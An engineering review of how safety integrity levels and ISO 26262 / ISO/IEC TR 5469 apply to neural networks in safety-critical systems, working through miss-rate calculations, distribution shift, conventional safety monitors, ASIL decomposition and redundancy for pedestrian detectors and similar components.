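Testers usually measure a detector's error rate per image, while the bands give dangerous failures per hour or per demand. Suppose a camera takes 10 images a second and the network misses a pedestrian in 0.1 per cent of them. The network then processes 36,000 images an hour and misses a pedestrian in 36 of them.

Most of these misses are harmless if the braking software can wait for the next image. Suppose that only ten misses in a row, a full second without a detection, are dangerous. The number of dangerous events per hour is then

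N p (1 − r) r⁹

where N is the 36,000 images, p is the miss rate of 0.001, and r is the probability that another miss follows a miss. The product N p is the 36 misses. A fraction 1 − r of them end a run of misses, so N p (1 − r) is the number of runs, and a run reaches ten images with probability r⁹.

| Probability that another miss follows a miss | Runs of misses per hour | Dangerous events per hour |
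|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (independent misses) | 36 | 4 × 10⁻²⁶ |
| 0.5 | 18 | 0.035 |
| 0.9 | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.33 |

The network has the same per-image score in every row. If its misses were independent, it would far exceed SIL 4, but if r is 0.9, the car would face a dangerous event more than once an hour. The rate of dangerous events is lower when r is 0.99 because the 36 misses form fewer, longer runs.

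The calculation assumes that a pedestrian is in view for the whole hour, that the miss rate stays constant, and that each result depends only on the previous one. It counts a run of ten or more misses as one event. If a pedestrian were in view for only three minutes of every hour, the 1.4 events would fall to 0.07, which is still 7,000 times the SIL 1 limit.

Because successive images are so similar, the least realistic assumption is that misses are independent. Testers therefore need to record how long misses last as well as how many occur.

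Lohn makes the opposite simplification by counting every wrong image as a failure. He calculates that a classifier processing ten images a second would need an accuracy of 0.99999997 to stay below one failure in 1,000 hours, the rate he matches to the second-lowest aircraft level. The best image classifiers of 2020 got more than one image in 100 wrong. Lohn concluded that AI had to become more reliable before testing became the problem. That conclusion is too pessimistic for a system that can tolerate isolated errors, but he also notes that engineers can build a reliable system from less reliable components.

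### Deriving a miss rate from a safety target

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, derives the performance a model needs on images from the hazard its failure could cause. His example is a camera system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. The pilots are also looking for the signs, so a failure of the alert has only minor severity and is allowed at most once in 1,000 flight hours. Pai uses a fault tree, a diagram that traces a system failure to failures of its parts, to set the sign detector's allowed probability of missing a sign at 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation.

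Pai expects regulators to require a numerical target of this kind for learned components, in addition to the usual design assurance level.

The system examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches and confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least six. It fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more. If p is the miss rate per image and the misses are independent, the probability of failure is

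P(failure) = Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the 12 images. This equals 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124, and Pai rounds the requirement down to 0.1. The network may therefore miss the sign in one image out of ten, a far easier target than Lohn's 0.99999997. Much of the difference comes from having 12 chances to see the sign.

Pai acknowledges that successive images are not independent. He argues that the formula can still set the requirements, provided that testers verify them by testing the system on realistic image sequences, not by using the formula.

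This defence is only partly convincing. Suppose the network misses exactly 10 per cent of images overall, but after one miss it misses the next image with probability 0.9. The probability that it misses all of the first seven images is then 0.1 × 0.9⁶, or 0.053, which is more than 250 times the allowed failure probability. Such a network would meet the requirement for single images but fail the requirement for taxi operations. The safety case should therefore rely on the requirement for taxi operations and use the miss rate per image as an early check during training.

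Pai also works out how many test images would show that the network's error rate is close to the measured one. The bound he uses is

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

where ε is the tolerated difference and δ the chance of exceeding it. With ε = 0.012 and δ = 0.001, testers need 26,393 independent images. They could instead test the target directly. By the 3/p rule, 15,000 taxi operations past a sign without a missed alert would be enough for 95 per cent confidence, whether or not the images within each approach are independent.

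The example leaves out false alarms, and Pai says this makes the requirements too optimistic. Lowering the threshold from six detections to five would catch more signs but might produce more warnings about signs that aren't there.

### Inputs unlike the training data

A measured failure rate applies only to inputs like those in the test. Dietterich (2025) points out that the statistical guarantees of learning theory hold only for inputs from the same distribution as the training data. New streets, weather or cameras can change the distribution of inputs in service, which engineers call distribution shift.

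Lohn tested how quickly performance falls under such a shift. He took 1,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and altered them in ten ways, such as blurring them, adding noise, darkening them and covering part of the picture, each at ten strengths. He then ran five existing networks on the altered images without retraining them.

Accuracy mostly fell gradually, but how it fell depended on the alteration and the network. All five networks were less accurate on images with many small patches, which resemble snow, than on images with a single patch covering the same area. Inception was comparatively stable against noise but did poorly when images were brightened or darkened. A network's good result in fog is therefore weak evidence about how it will perform in low sun.

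Lohn found a similar pattern in published results for Deep Speech 2, a speech-recognition system. It got 3.1 per cent of words wrong on one set of newspaper text read aloud, compared with 5.0 per cent for human listeners. On real recordings with background noise, the system got 21.6 per cent wrong and the listeners 11.8 per cent.

He concluded that neural networks are less brittle than their reputation suggests. The results support this for ordinary accuracy but provide little evidence about safety. A fall in accuracy from 99.9 to 99 per cent would look small on his graphs, but it multiplies the failure rate by ten. The image networks are also old, and newer ones may lose less accuracy under these alterations.

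Developers could try to make a network detect unfamiliar inputs and hand over control. Lohn thinks this is useful only when there is something safe to hand over to. A car without a steering wheel can't pass control to a sleeping passenger, so its developers have to know how well the network performs on unfamiliar inputs.

He therefore suggests a third kind of SIL, alongside the hourly and per-demand ones. Certifiers would sort inputs into classes from "in-distribution" to "very far" out of distribution, estimate how often each class occurs, and set a required performance for each.

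Suppose 95 per cent of a car's encounters with pedestrians happen in clear weather, where the detector misses 0.1 per cent of them. Another 4 per cent happen in light rain, where it misses 1 per cent, and 1 per cent happen in heavy rain, where it misses 10 per cent. The overall miss rate is 0.235 per cent, more than twice the clear-weather rate, and heavy rain causes over 40 per cent of the misses. If the car moves to a city where heavy rain accounts for 5 per cent of encounters and clear weather for 91 per cent, the overall rate rises to 0.63 per cent.

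Lohn's classes would show such differences for changes engineers can measure, such as rain, but like a catalogue of scenarios, they would not cover situations nobody has thought of.

### Weighting errors by use

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, developed a more detailed version of this weighting. They use an operational profile, which describes how likely each input is in service. They divide the possible inputs into small cells and calculate

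λ = Σ wᵢ λᵢ

where wᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, λᵢ is the probability that the network misclassifies an input from that cell, and λ is the overall probability of misclassification.

Zhao and colleagues demonstrate the method on a problem set by Siemens Mobility, in which a network must classify points in a square. The closest points with different labels are about 0.004 apart, so they divide the square into 250 × 250 cells with sides of 0.004 and assume each cell has only one correct label. They estimate the weights from the density of the data, then test the network on random points within each cell. If a cell contains data points with different labels, they assume the network is always wrong there.

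| Data set | Error on the ordinary test | Estimated probability of misclassification |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens Mobility points | 1.80% | 0.49% |
| Artificial points, sparse | 8.00% | 0.83% |
| Artificial points, dense | 0.79% | 0.52% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 2.35% | 3.65% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 8.53% | 23.4% |

For the Siemens Mobility points, the network's ordinary test error falls in the SIL 1 band for low demand, while the new estimate for the same network falls in the SIL 2 band. Zhao and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the network's robustness, meaning that its answer rarely changes when a point moves slightly.

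One reason to distrust the lower figure is that many cells may contain no data points, so nobody knows their correct labels. For these cells, Zhao and colleagues use the label that the network gives most often in the cell. If the network gives the same wrong label throughout an empty cell, the method counts that label as correct. They recognise this weakness and suggest that people could label such regions. But the upper confidence limit they report, 0.4899 per cent, is barely above the estimate of 0.4891 per cent because it does not account for this uncertainty.

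The method also requires a lot of computation for images, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Zhao and colleagues compressed the MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs into 8 and 16 dimensions and examined only the most heavily used cells. At the reported times per cell, processing these one after another would take about 20 hours for the 170,000 MNIST cells and 43 hours for the 23,000 CIFAR-10 cells. They give no confidence limit for either dataset. Examining only the most common cells is also a poor fit for safety, since the cells left out may include cases such as wheelchair users at night.

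Still, separating the weights from the error rates is useful. A manufacturer that wants to sell a car in a second city could record unlabelled images there, update the weights, and see how the estimated failure rate changes. It would need new labels only for images of kinds the old tests didn't adequately cover.

### Failure records with missing detail

Manufacturers can also learn from operational records once their cars are in service. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines what happens when those records show that the software failed but not how.

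In one example, a classifier in a self-driving car either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. It can intervene unnecessarily, with probability P, or fail to intervene when it should, with probability Q. The assessor wants to be 95 per cent confident that P + Q is below a bound b.

A Bayesian assessor starts with beliefs about P and Q and updates them as evidence arrives. Few people could justify a complete set of starting beliefs, so Salako and Muhammad ask for only a few. The assessor in their example is 90 per cent confident that P + Q is at most about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, and certain that neither P nor Q is below 10⁻¹⁵. The method then searches all starting beliefs that fit these statements for the ones least favourable to the software. The resulting confidence is

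a L₂ / (a L₂ + (1 − a) L₁)

where a is the initial 90 per cent confidence. L₂ is the lowest probability that software meeting the target would produce the observed record, and L₁ is the highest probability that software worse than b would produce it.

Recording the type of failure makes no difference until the classifier first fails. Suppose that happens after about 9 × 10¹¹ correct classifications, which would take 25 million hours at ten a second. To return to 95 per cent confidence, an assessor who does not know the type of failure then needs roughly 10¹⁰ further correct classifications (280,000 hours at the same rate), while an assessor who knows it needs about 10¹³ (280 million hours).

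An assessor who knows which type of failure occurred needs more evidence than one who knows only that something failed. Suppose the classifier failed to intervene. A sceptic who knows this can imagine good software that almost never makes this error but makes the opposite one at nearly the permitted rate. Such software would be very unlikely to produce the observed failure and not especially likely to produce the long clean record, so these observations count strongly against it. A sceptic who knows only that something failed has to consider the combined rate of both types. If that rate is almost zero, the clean record is easy to explain, and if it is close to the permitted rate, the failure is easier to explain.

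If the assessor sets a minimum for the sum P + Q but not for each type, the confidence drops to zero after one failure of known type and never recovers. Even a worst-case method can therefore give an optimistic answer when the records leave out important information, such as the failure type. When types are missing, Salako and Muhammad suggest repeating the calculation for every possible combination and using the lowest confidence. For two unlabelled failures, the combinations are two unnecessary interventions, two missed interventions, or one of each.

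They also check the assumption that successive classifications are independent, using a separate example with a bound of 0.01 in which each outcome can depend on the previous one. Confidence at first rises as correct classifications accumulate. But if the assessor has any doubt about independence, confidence eventually falls towards zero, because a poor classifier could also produce a long clean record on an easy stretch of road. The same dependence between successive results explains the difference between 4 × 10⁻²⁶ and 1.4 dangerous events an hour.

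The reliability targets are illustrative, and Salako and Muhammad do not convert failures per classification into hazards per hour. They also assume that investigators can identify every failure correctly. This is difficult after an intervention, because investigators have to simulate what would have happened without it. The results apply only between significant software updates.

For each pedestrian-detector error, the manufacturer should record whether the network missed a person or reported one who wasn't there, how many images the error lasted, and the conditions at the time. A fleet record labelled only "perception error" would be of little use. The manufacturer should decide what to record before the first cars go on sale, because it may be impossible to recover missing details later.

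## Placing the high level on a conventional monitor

Even with good records, a manufacturer may never collect enough evidence that a neural network meets a high integrity level. One proposal avoids this problem by keeping the existing definitions of the levels but not assigning a high level to the network. The network does the difficult work, while a separate monitor built by established methods checks or limits the network's output and can force the system into a safe state.

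*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) describes this approach most clearly. Developers look for causes that could disable both the learned component and the monitor, and for failures that could spread from one to the other. Once they remove these, they can treat the learned component as not safety-related. They develop the monitor to the SIL or ASIL the component would otherwise have needed. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), engineers already use monitors in aircraft, railways and nuclear plants, because a monitor limits how much of the system needs to be highly trusted.

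### Three architectures

ISO/IEC TR 5469 says that machine learning does not change the principles of safe architecture, and that a system that tolerates failures is preferable to one that relies only on better AI. It describes three architectures, which developers can combine.

One approach is detection and switching, in which a detector checks for signs that the model may be producing unsafe output and, if it finds them, the system switches to a back-up, such as a simpler controller or a power cut. The detector can check whether the input resembles the training data, whether the output stays within known bounds, or whether the model's internal values look unusual. ISO/IEC warn that simple bounds on the input are unlikely to reveal gaps in the training data, and that classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence. The detector may also be a learned model, but then its developers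 have to justify its independence from the model it checks.

Another approach is supervision within limits, sometimes called a safety cage. A conventional function calculates which outputs are safe and blocks or limits any others, while the model keeps running. If the limits are too tight, the system just follows them, and its developers gain nothing from using a learned model.

The remaining architecture is redundancy, in which the system takes a vote among several models or combines their outputs. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) presents it as the option for developers who have neither a safe back-up nor known safe limits.

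### A robot with a speed limit

Suppose a learned model controls a robot arm that works beside people, and the risk assessment finds that the arm cannot injure anyone below 0.25 metres per second. A monitor reads the speed from sensors on the joints and stops the arm if it moves too fast. Stopping takes time, so the monitor has to act early. If the model can accelerate the arm by at most 1 metre per second squared, and the brakes respond in 0.05 seconds, the monitor must act at

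0.25 − 1 × 0.05 = 0.20 metres per second

Engineers can state this requirement in a sentence, implement it in a few lines of code and test it with a separate speed sensor. The monitor needs no information from the model. Even if the model issued commands at random, the arm would stay below the limit, so the monitor could have SIL 3 while the model had none. A force limit works the same way with a force sensor.

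The proposal works well here because a conventional sensor can measure the hazard directly. But it covers only the hazard the engineers chose to measure, so the speed limit would not protect someone from a sharp tool that the arm was moving slowly.

### Dividing an ASIL between two elements

ISO 26262 has a formal rule for sharing a level. In ASIL decomposition, two independent elements each implement the same safety requirement, and each may receive a lower ASIL than the original. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2011) permits these splits:

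| Original requirement | Permitted splits |
|---|---|
| ASIL D | C + A, B + B, or D + QM |
| ASIL C | B + A, or C + QM |
| ASIL B | A + A, or B + QM |

If QM counts as 0, A as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4, the levels in each split add up to the original level. Developers may choose higher levels than these but not lower ones. The current edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), lists extra guidance on dependent failures among its main changes, but no change to the splits.

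Each element must satisfy the original requirement by itself. If the elements are not sufficiently independent, both keep the original ASIL, and two copies of the same software are generally not independent enough. If one element monitors the other, the monitor should get the higher of the two levels. Any part that switches between the elements generally cannot have a reduced level.

Companies do not always follow these conditions closely. *ASIL Decomposition* (2013), written by people who helped develop ISO 26262, reports that some uses of the method do not fully match the standard's intent.

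### What level would the network need?

Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, apply decomposition to neural networks in a framework called FAME (Formal Assurance and Monitoring Environment). Engineers write safety rules in signal temporal logic, a notation for how measured quantities may change over time. One example is

G((dist < 30 ∧ is_ped) ⇒ F[0, 0.1](conf > 0.8))

G means "always" and F[0, 0.1] means "at some point in the next 0.1 seconds". So whenever a pedestrian is less than 30 metres away, the network's confidence must exceed 0.8 within 0.1 seconds. A software tool turns this rule into a small monitor that runs beside the network and triggers a safe response if the network breaks the rule.

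Yang and Wang suggest pairing a network responsible for an ASIL D function with a monitor at, for example, ASIL B, plus a verified way of reaching a safe state. They do not say what level the network itself would need. With a monitor at ASIL B, ISO 26262 allows only the B + B split, so the network would also have to meet ASIL B, and its developers would have to follow the method tables they hoped to avoid. With a monitor at ASIL C, the network would still have to meet ASIL A. Only a monitor at ASIL D would let the developers build the network under ordinary quality management.

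FAME's monitor might be simple enough for ASIL D. In Yang and Wang's tests, it used less than 0.1 per cent of the processor time that the network needed, and under a megabyte of memory. But the monitor would also have to satisfy the requirement "brake for people in the car's path" by itself. The rule they tested applies only to objects that the network has classified as pedestrians, so if the network never reports a person, the monitor has nothing to check. The monitor is also not independent of the network, because it takes the network's labels as input, including any wrong ones.

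### FAME's experiments

Yang and Wang tested FAME in the driving simulator CARLA with the image-recognition network YOLOv4. When the network classified an object within 30 metres ahead as a pedestrian, its confidence had to stay above 0.8 in at least 90 per cent of images. Half of the 200 scenarios were ordinary, and the others included rain, fog, glare and partly hidden pedestrians.

The monitor raised no false alarms in the 100 ordinary scenarios. In the 100 difficult ones, the network failed to meet the requirement 31 times, and the monitor detected 29 of these failures (93.5 per cent). In one case, low sun dazzled the camera for about 1.5 seconds, and the network missed a pedestrian in 12 consecutive images. The monitor raised the alarm because a person it was already tracking had disappeared without leaving the area. This result is useful for pedestrians whom the network finds and then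 loses.

Yang and Wang's result is much weaker evidence about pedestrians whom the network never finds. They counted failures by the same rule they built into the monitor, so a high detection rate is not surprising. In another of their examples, a mailbox partly hid a pedestrian and the network's confidence fell to 0.6 for three images, but the network never lost the person. The sample is also small: with two of 31 failures undetected, the monitor's true miss rate could be as high as 21 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

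In both undetected failures, the network confidently gave the pedestrian a wrong label, such as "statue". Yang and Wang attribute this to a gap in the specification and propose adding a rule that the network must never label a true pedestrian as a statue. A simulator can supply the true label needed to check this rule, but on a real road the monitor would need some other way to recognize that the "statue" was a person, which the network has just failed to do.

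### A missed pedestrian

A monitor therefore needs its own way of detecting people to catch cases where the network misses a pedestrian. If a conventional program could do this well enough to meet ASIL D in every condition, the car would not need the network for safety.

Defenders of monitors can reply that the monitor's task is easier, because it only has to detect that something is in the way. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) describes a simple monitor that compares the distance measured by lidar, a laser sensor, with the distance from a stereo camera, and a more complex one that applies a set of equations and constraints for safe driving. The paper also lists the monitor's feasibility as a design challenge.

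Suppose a lidar monitor brakes for any solid object in the car's path. At 50 kilometres per hour, or 13.9 metres per second, with a response time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 8 metres per second squared, the car needs

13.9 × 0.3 + 13.9² / (2 × 8) ≈ 16.2 metres

to stop. If someone steps into its path 10 metres ahead, it will hit them at about 36 kilometres per hour. To prevent this, the monitor would have to brake while the person was still on the kerb. It would then also brake for lamp posts and people waiting for a bus, unless it could recognise who was about to cross, which is a job for a neural network.

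Restricting the operating conditions makes the monitor's task easier. A driverless shuttle limited to 15 kilometres per hour can stop in about 4.1 metres, even if it brakes at only 3 metres per second squared to protect standing passengers. The same lidar monitor would stop it well before it reached someone 10 metres ahead.

A restriction can also lower the level itself. Lohn gives the example of limiting autonomous vehicles to sunny, dry regions, which reduces their exposure to dangerous situations. If the shuttle ran only on a fenced harbour road where people rarely walk, its exposure rating might fall from E4 to E2, which would lower the ASIL for a missed pedestrian from D to B. Conventional software can enforce such restrictions by checking the vehicle's position and speed and the reading from a rain sensor. This gives the manufacturer a workable safety argument, but the restrictions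 make the vehicle less useful.

### Giving the monitor one of two requirements

A monitor can still help a car with a driver by taking over one of the car's safety requirements. Developers must decompose each requirement separately, and the emergency brake has two. It must not miss a pedestrian, which was rated ASIL B, and it must not brake hard when no one is there, which was rated ASIL D.

Suppose a conventional monitor allows hard braking only when radar also detects an object ahead. The monitor could then take on the ASIL D requirement to prevent unnecessary braking, and the network would have to meet only the ASIL B requirement to avoid missing pedestrians. This solves the earlier problem that one set of parameters has to meet both requirements.

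Requiring radar confirmation also creates new misses. If the radar fails to confirm two pedestrians in 100, the car will not brake hard for those two, even if the network detected them. The developers would have to count these misses against the ASIL B requirement, and they would still need a way to show that the network meets ASIL B.

### Networks with the same blind spots

If no conventional monitor is adequate, developers may use a second network. ISO/IEC lists several ways to make networks fail differently, including using different teams, labelling rules, training data, sensors and types of AI. Salay and Czarnecki also consider diverse models and training sets a usable method under ISO 26262.

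Diversity helps less when some people are hard for every network to detect. Suppose that 2 per cent of encounters are with wheelchair users in the rain, and each of two networks misses 40 per cent of them. In all other encounters, each network misses 0.2 per cent. Each then misses about 1 per cent overall, so if their errors were independent, both would miss the same person once in 10,000 encounters. The actual probability is

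0.02 × 0.4² + 0.98 × 0.002² ≈ 0.0032

or about once in 310 encounters, 32 times as often. This calculation even assumes that the networks err independently within each group. Networks trained on similar images, with labels drawn under the same rules, would probably do worse.

Testers can detect such a strong dependence fairly quickly. In 3,000 encounters, two independent networks would miss the same person 0.3 times on average, but these two would do so about ten times. Ruling out a weak dependence would take far more encounters. ISO/IEC suggest using simulation to show that redundant networks have no common failures, but a simulation can reveal only failures in the scenes it includes.

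A railway proposal relies less on differences between neural networks. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) studied driverless freight trains and concluded from the available performance data that neural networks without redundancy cannot reach the hazard rates for SIL 3. They propose two channels, one of which uses conventional image processing without AI. When both channels report an obstacle, the system uses the shorter distance estimate. Developers would still have to test statistically whether the channels fail independently.

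Pairing a network with a conventional monitor is a better basis for redundancy than pairing two similar networks, because the conventional channel cannot inherit errors from the training data. Fog or a dirty lens may still affect both channels, so it would help to give them different kinds of sensor. The approach also suits a train better than a car, since a train runs on a fixed track and people nearby are less likely to step in front of it.

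### Redundancy inside a transformer

*Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing the redundancy inside a single large model. A transformer, the type of neural network on which large language models are based, learns which parts of its input to combine. In the proposed design, separate encoders convert camera images, lidar measurements and other data into lists of numbers in a shared format. The transformer combines these numbers, and decoders turn the result into outputs such as boxes around objects or driving commands. If the camera fails, the lidar encoder can still supply information.

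Kirchner and colleagues compare the separate encoders to the independent elements in ASIL decomposition, and the stage that combines them to a voting mechanism. However, the design does not meet ISO 26262's conditions for decomposition. An encoder produces numbers for the rest of the network to process, so it cannot satisfy a requirement such as "brake for people in the car's path" by itself. All the encoders also depend on the same transformer and decoders, where an error affects the processing of data from every sensor.

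The implementation they describe weakens the independence further. It projects the lidar measurements onto the camera image, aligns the two, and passes the combined data through one image encoder. A mistake in the alignment could therefore corrupt both sources.

The design might well make a car more tolerant of a broken sensor, which would be worthwhile in itself. Kirchner and colleagues present it as a concept and report no experiments. They leave it to future work to verify independence and to monitor the stage that combines the sensors.

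### The cost of false stops

Any monitor that can stop a car can also stop it unnecessarily. Yang and Wang recognise this danger and calculate from 100 ordinary runs without a false alarm that the true false-alarm rate is at most 3.6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. They call this strong evidence of reliability, but it is far too weak for a car in daily use.

Suppose each run represents one encounter with a pedestrian, and the network misses one pedestrian in 1,000. In 100,000 encounters, the network would miss 100 pedestrians, and the monitor would catch about 94 of those misses. At a false-alarm rate of 3.6 per cent, the monitor would also raise about 3,600 false alarms, or 38 for every correct one. The true rate may be much lower, but Yang and Wang would need about 30,000 runs without a false alarm to show that it is below one in 10,000.

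The harm depends on what the car does after an alarm. Yang and Wang describe milder responses than an emergency stop, such as slowing down, leaving a larger gap to the car in front and alerting the driver. These responses make false alarms less dangerous, though slowing down may not be enough to save a pedestrian already in the road.

### When stopping is not safe

The robot arm has an obvious safe state, because people can walk away from it once it stops. A car in the fast lane of a motorway has no obvious safe state, because stopping there could cause a crash, and switching off lane centering is safe only if something else can steer. For such cases, ISO 26262 requires developers to show that the independent elements will be available when needed.

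A simple back-up could follow the last known curve of the lane for a few seconds while the car slows down. To pull over, it would also have to find the shoulder and check for other vehicles, which brings back the problem of perception.

Some systems have a safe state only part of the time. If a learned model guides an aircraft's landing by camera, a monitor can tell the autopilot to abandon the approach and climb away, but this works only while the aircraft has enough height, speed and fuel. ISO/IEC make a similar point about systems with inertia, for which the monitor must check that a safe state can still be reached. The aircraft's developers would therefore have to set the monitor to act while the autopilot can still climb away, even though an earlier limit would make it abandon more approaches unnecessarily.

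## Adding a classification for the kind of software

Where no conventional monitor is adequate, the network itself has to meet the integrity level. ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024, offers a way to approach this without redefining the levels. The hazard analysis still sets the SIL, and a second classification describes the software and its use. ISO/IEC hold that the safety level a system needs does not depend on whether it uses AI. The second classification concerns how far developers can rely on existing standards to reach that level.

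### Technology classes and usage levels

Developers can build and review class I technology using existing functional safety standards. For class II, those standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional requirements and methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. For class III, nobody knows an adequate set of methods.

The classes apply to each element of a product rather than to the whole product. The pedestrian detector's trained parameters depend on arithmetic libraries, a compiler and a computer chip. A reviewer can check a C++ multiplication library against its specification, so ISO/IEC put such libraries in class I. The trained network that uses them is more likely to be in class II or III.

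The usage level describes how directly the AI affects a safety function. The examples in the table show how the levels might apply to a car with an emergency brake.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, with automatic decisions possible | A network finds pedestrians for the brake |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, without automatic decisions | A network reports a dirty camera lens |
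| B1 | Development tool only, for a function that can decide automatically | A language model drafts code for the brake |
| B2 | Development tool only, for a function that cannot decide automatically | A language model drafts code for a display of brake faults |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | A learned cruise control keeps a larger gap, so the car needs its emergency brake less often |
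| D | Outside the safety function and separated so that it has no effect on it | A voice assistant runs on an isolated computer |

Level C can matter more than its place near the bottom suggests. If a plant needs the safety function once a year and the function fails one time in 200, a hazardous event occurs about once in 200 years. If a new learned controller runs the plant closer to its limits and the function has to act five times a year, a hazardous event occurs about once in 40 years, even though the function is unchanged and the controller is not part of it.

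### Combining the two scales

ISO/IEC give an entry for every combination of class and usage level, but there are only three different answers:

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, B1, B2, C | Use the risk-reduction concepts of existing standards | Use those concepts and an appropriate set of additional requirements | No adequate set of methods known |
| D | Use the concepts of existing standards | Use the concepts of existing standards | Use the concepts of existing standards |

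At levels A1 to C, the model may learn only during development. At level D it may also learn in use.

The entry for class II is the same at all five usage levels from A1 to C. It shows developers that they need additional requirements, but not whether a network that applies the brakes needs more of them than one that reports a dirty lens. ISO/IEC say that the effectiveness of the additional methods varies with the usage level, but both of their worked examples are at A1.

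To find the additional requirements, developers divide the AI system into three stages: collecting data, learning from the data and from human knowledge, and producing outputs. For each stage they list the properties they want, such as robustness to small changes in the input. They then look for methods to achieve each property, and they set criteria for accepting the results. Finally, they must argue, for example in a safety case, that meeting these criteria keeps the risk acceptable. The procedure resembles AMLAS and, like AMLAS, it leaves developers to decide how much evidence is enough.

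### Applying the tables of IEC 61508

Annex A of TR 5469 goes through the technique tables in the software part of IEC 61508 and comments on whether developers can use each technique for AI. Its main verdicts are:

| Techniques | Verdict for AI elements |
|---|---|
| Tracing software requirements back to safety requirements | Usable for general libraries; sometimes difficult for a trained model |
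| Fault detection, diverse monitors, graceful degradation | Usable |
| Stateless design | Not appropriate |
| Choice of programming language, coding standards | Usable for general libraries; very difficult for a trained model |
| Functional, performance and probabilistic testing | Usable |
| Structural coverage, most static analysis | Usable for code, including code that describes a model, but less informative than usual |
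| Formal proof | Possible for portions, hardly for a whole application |
| Limits on module size and complexity | Need new measures, such as the number of nodes, connections or layers |
| Impact analysis and retesting after a change | Usable, if developers plan for foreseeable changes in advance |

In the comment on requirements, ISO/IEC usefully point to existing standards for industrial sensors, which define person detection through measurable sub-functions. A certain number of pixels or samples must return a value within a stated tolerance, whatever technology produces it.

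This suits one of their examples, a warehouse robot that uses a network to estimate the distance to anything in its cameras' view. Ordinary software then stops the robot if anything is too close. Testers can measure the true distance with a tape or a laser, so they do not have to agree on what counts as a person. The same approach would help the emergency brake less because, like the lidar monitor, it could not identify who was about to cross.

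A stateless program keeps nothing from one input to the next, which makes it easier to test because its answer cannot depend on earlier events. The verdict on stateless design is odd for the frozen pedestrian detector, which is already stateless because it processes each image separately. The verdict makes more sense for a model that remembers earlier images or continues to learn.

A technique can also be rated "usable" and still achieve little, since one photograph can be enough for full structural coverage. ISO/IEC acknowledge that covering the possible inputs is much harder, but they don't propose a substitute in that table. They agree with Salay and Czarnecki on coding guidelines.

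The annex's scope is also somewhat unclear. ISO/IEC intend it for class I elements, but many of its comments concern the kind of neural networks they put in class II elsewhere. The developers of a pedestrian detector could easily read it as permission to use only the ordinary tables. For the 2010 entry on AI fault correction, which *AI at work* (2021) describes as neutral at SIL 1, the annex records only that the IEC is reviewing it.

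### A small network that engineers can verify completely

ISO/IEC allow class I for a learned model if engineers can analyse and verify its parameters after training. The toy braking network with two neurons, which should brake whenever the distance d is less than twice the speed v, shows what such an analysis can achieve. It brakes if

max(0, 2v − d) − 3 max(0, v − 20) > 0

Up to 20 metres per second, the second term is zero. The network then brakes exactly when 2v − d is positive, which is the correct rule. Above 20 metres per second, it correctly does not brake when d is at least 2v. When d is less than 2v, it brakes only if

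2v − d > 3(v − 20), or d < 60 − v

The network therefore fails to brake whenever d is at least 60 − v but less than 2v. At 30 metres per second, it fails to brake for every obstacle between 30 and 60 metres away. Tests had covered every combination of active and inactive neurons without revealing any of these errors, but engineers can find them all with a few lines of algebra. If they change the 3 to 0, the same algebra proves that the network is correct for every speed and distance.

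After this correction, the network can be in class I at usage level A1. But the proof also shows that the network is unnecessary, since "brake if d is less than 2v" is a one-line program. The models that are easiest to put in class I will often be ones that ordinary code could have replaced.

The network that calculates a train's stopping distance is a better candidate, because its purpose is to do the calculation quickly. If it has 20 neurons of the same type, there are at most about a million combinations of active and inactive neurons, and for each combination the network is a linear formula. A computer can compare every formula with the correct stopping distance and report the largest error. With 100 neurons, there are too many combinations to check one by one. Better tools can rule out many at once, so the largest network that fits in class I will grow as the tools improve.

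### The pedestrian detector

ISO/IEC classify a very similar example, a network that interprets camera images for a car. They put it at usage level A1 because the car can act on the network's output automatically, and in class II because they can identify methods for achieving the properties it needs.

The developers must consider how to specify a pedestrian's appearance, how to understand the network's design, and whether the network can handle images that fall between its training examples. They must also consider whether it is still operating in conditions like those in its training data, whether small changes to an image alter its output, how much any redundant networks differ, and how to use its confidence scores.

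Of these, ISO/IEC describe only the specification in detail. Developers should specify the amount and type of data, the road and weather conditions, and the rules for labelling. In an example for lane boundaries, two people label every image independently and a third labels a random 10 per cent. Such a check would find many labelling mistakes in the pedestrian images, but it would not reveal that too few of them show wheelchair users, because annotators label only the images they receive.

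The car with a driver and the driverless shuttle get the same classification, class II at level A1, although a missed pedestrian is rated ASIL B in the car and ASIL D in the shuttle. A second scale should classify both the same way if it describes the technology and not the risk.

### A model that keeps learning

A manufacturer might let each car adjust its own detector on the road, for example by treating every sudden stop by the driver as a sign that the detector missed someone. After a month, no two cars would have the same parameters, and the factory test results would not apply exactly to any of them.

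The scheme does not accommodate this detector. It would be at usage level A1, where ISO/IEC allow learning only during development. This rule applies to every class, so even a small model that engineers verified completely before release could not keep learning in a safety function. The rule is sound because a proof about one set of parameters does not apply to the next.

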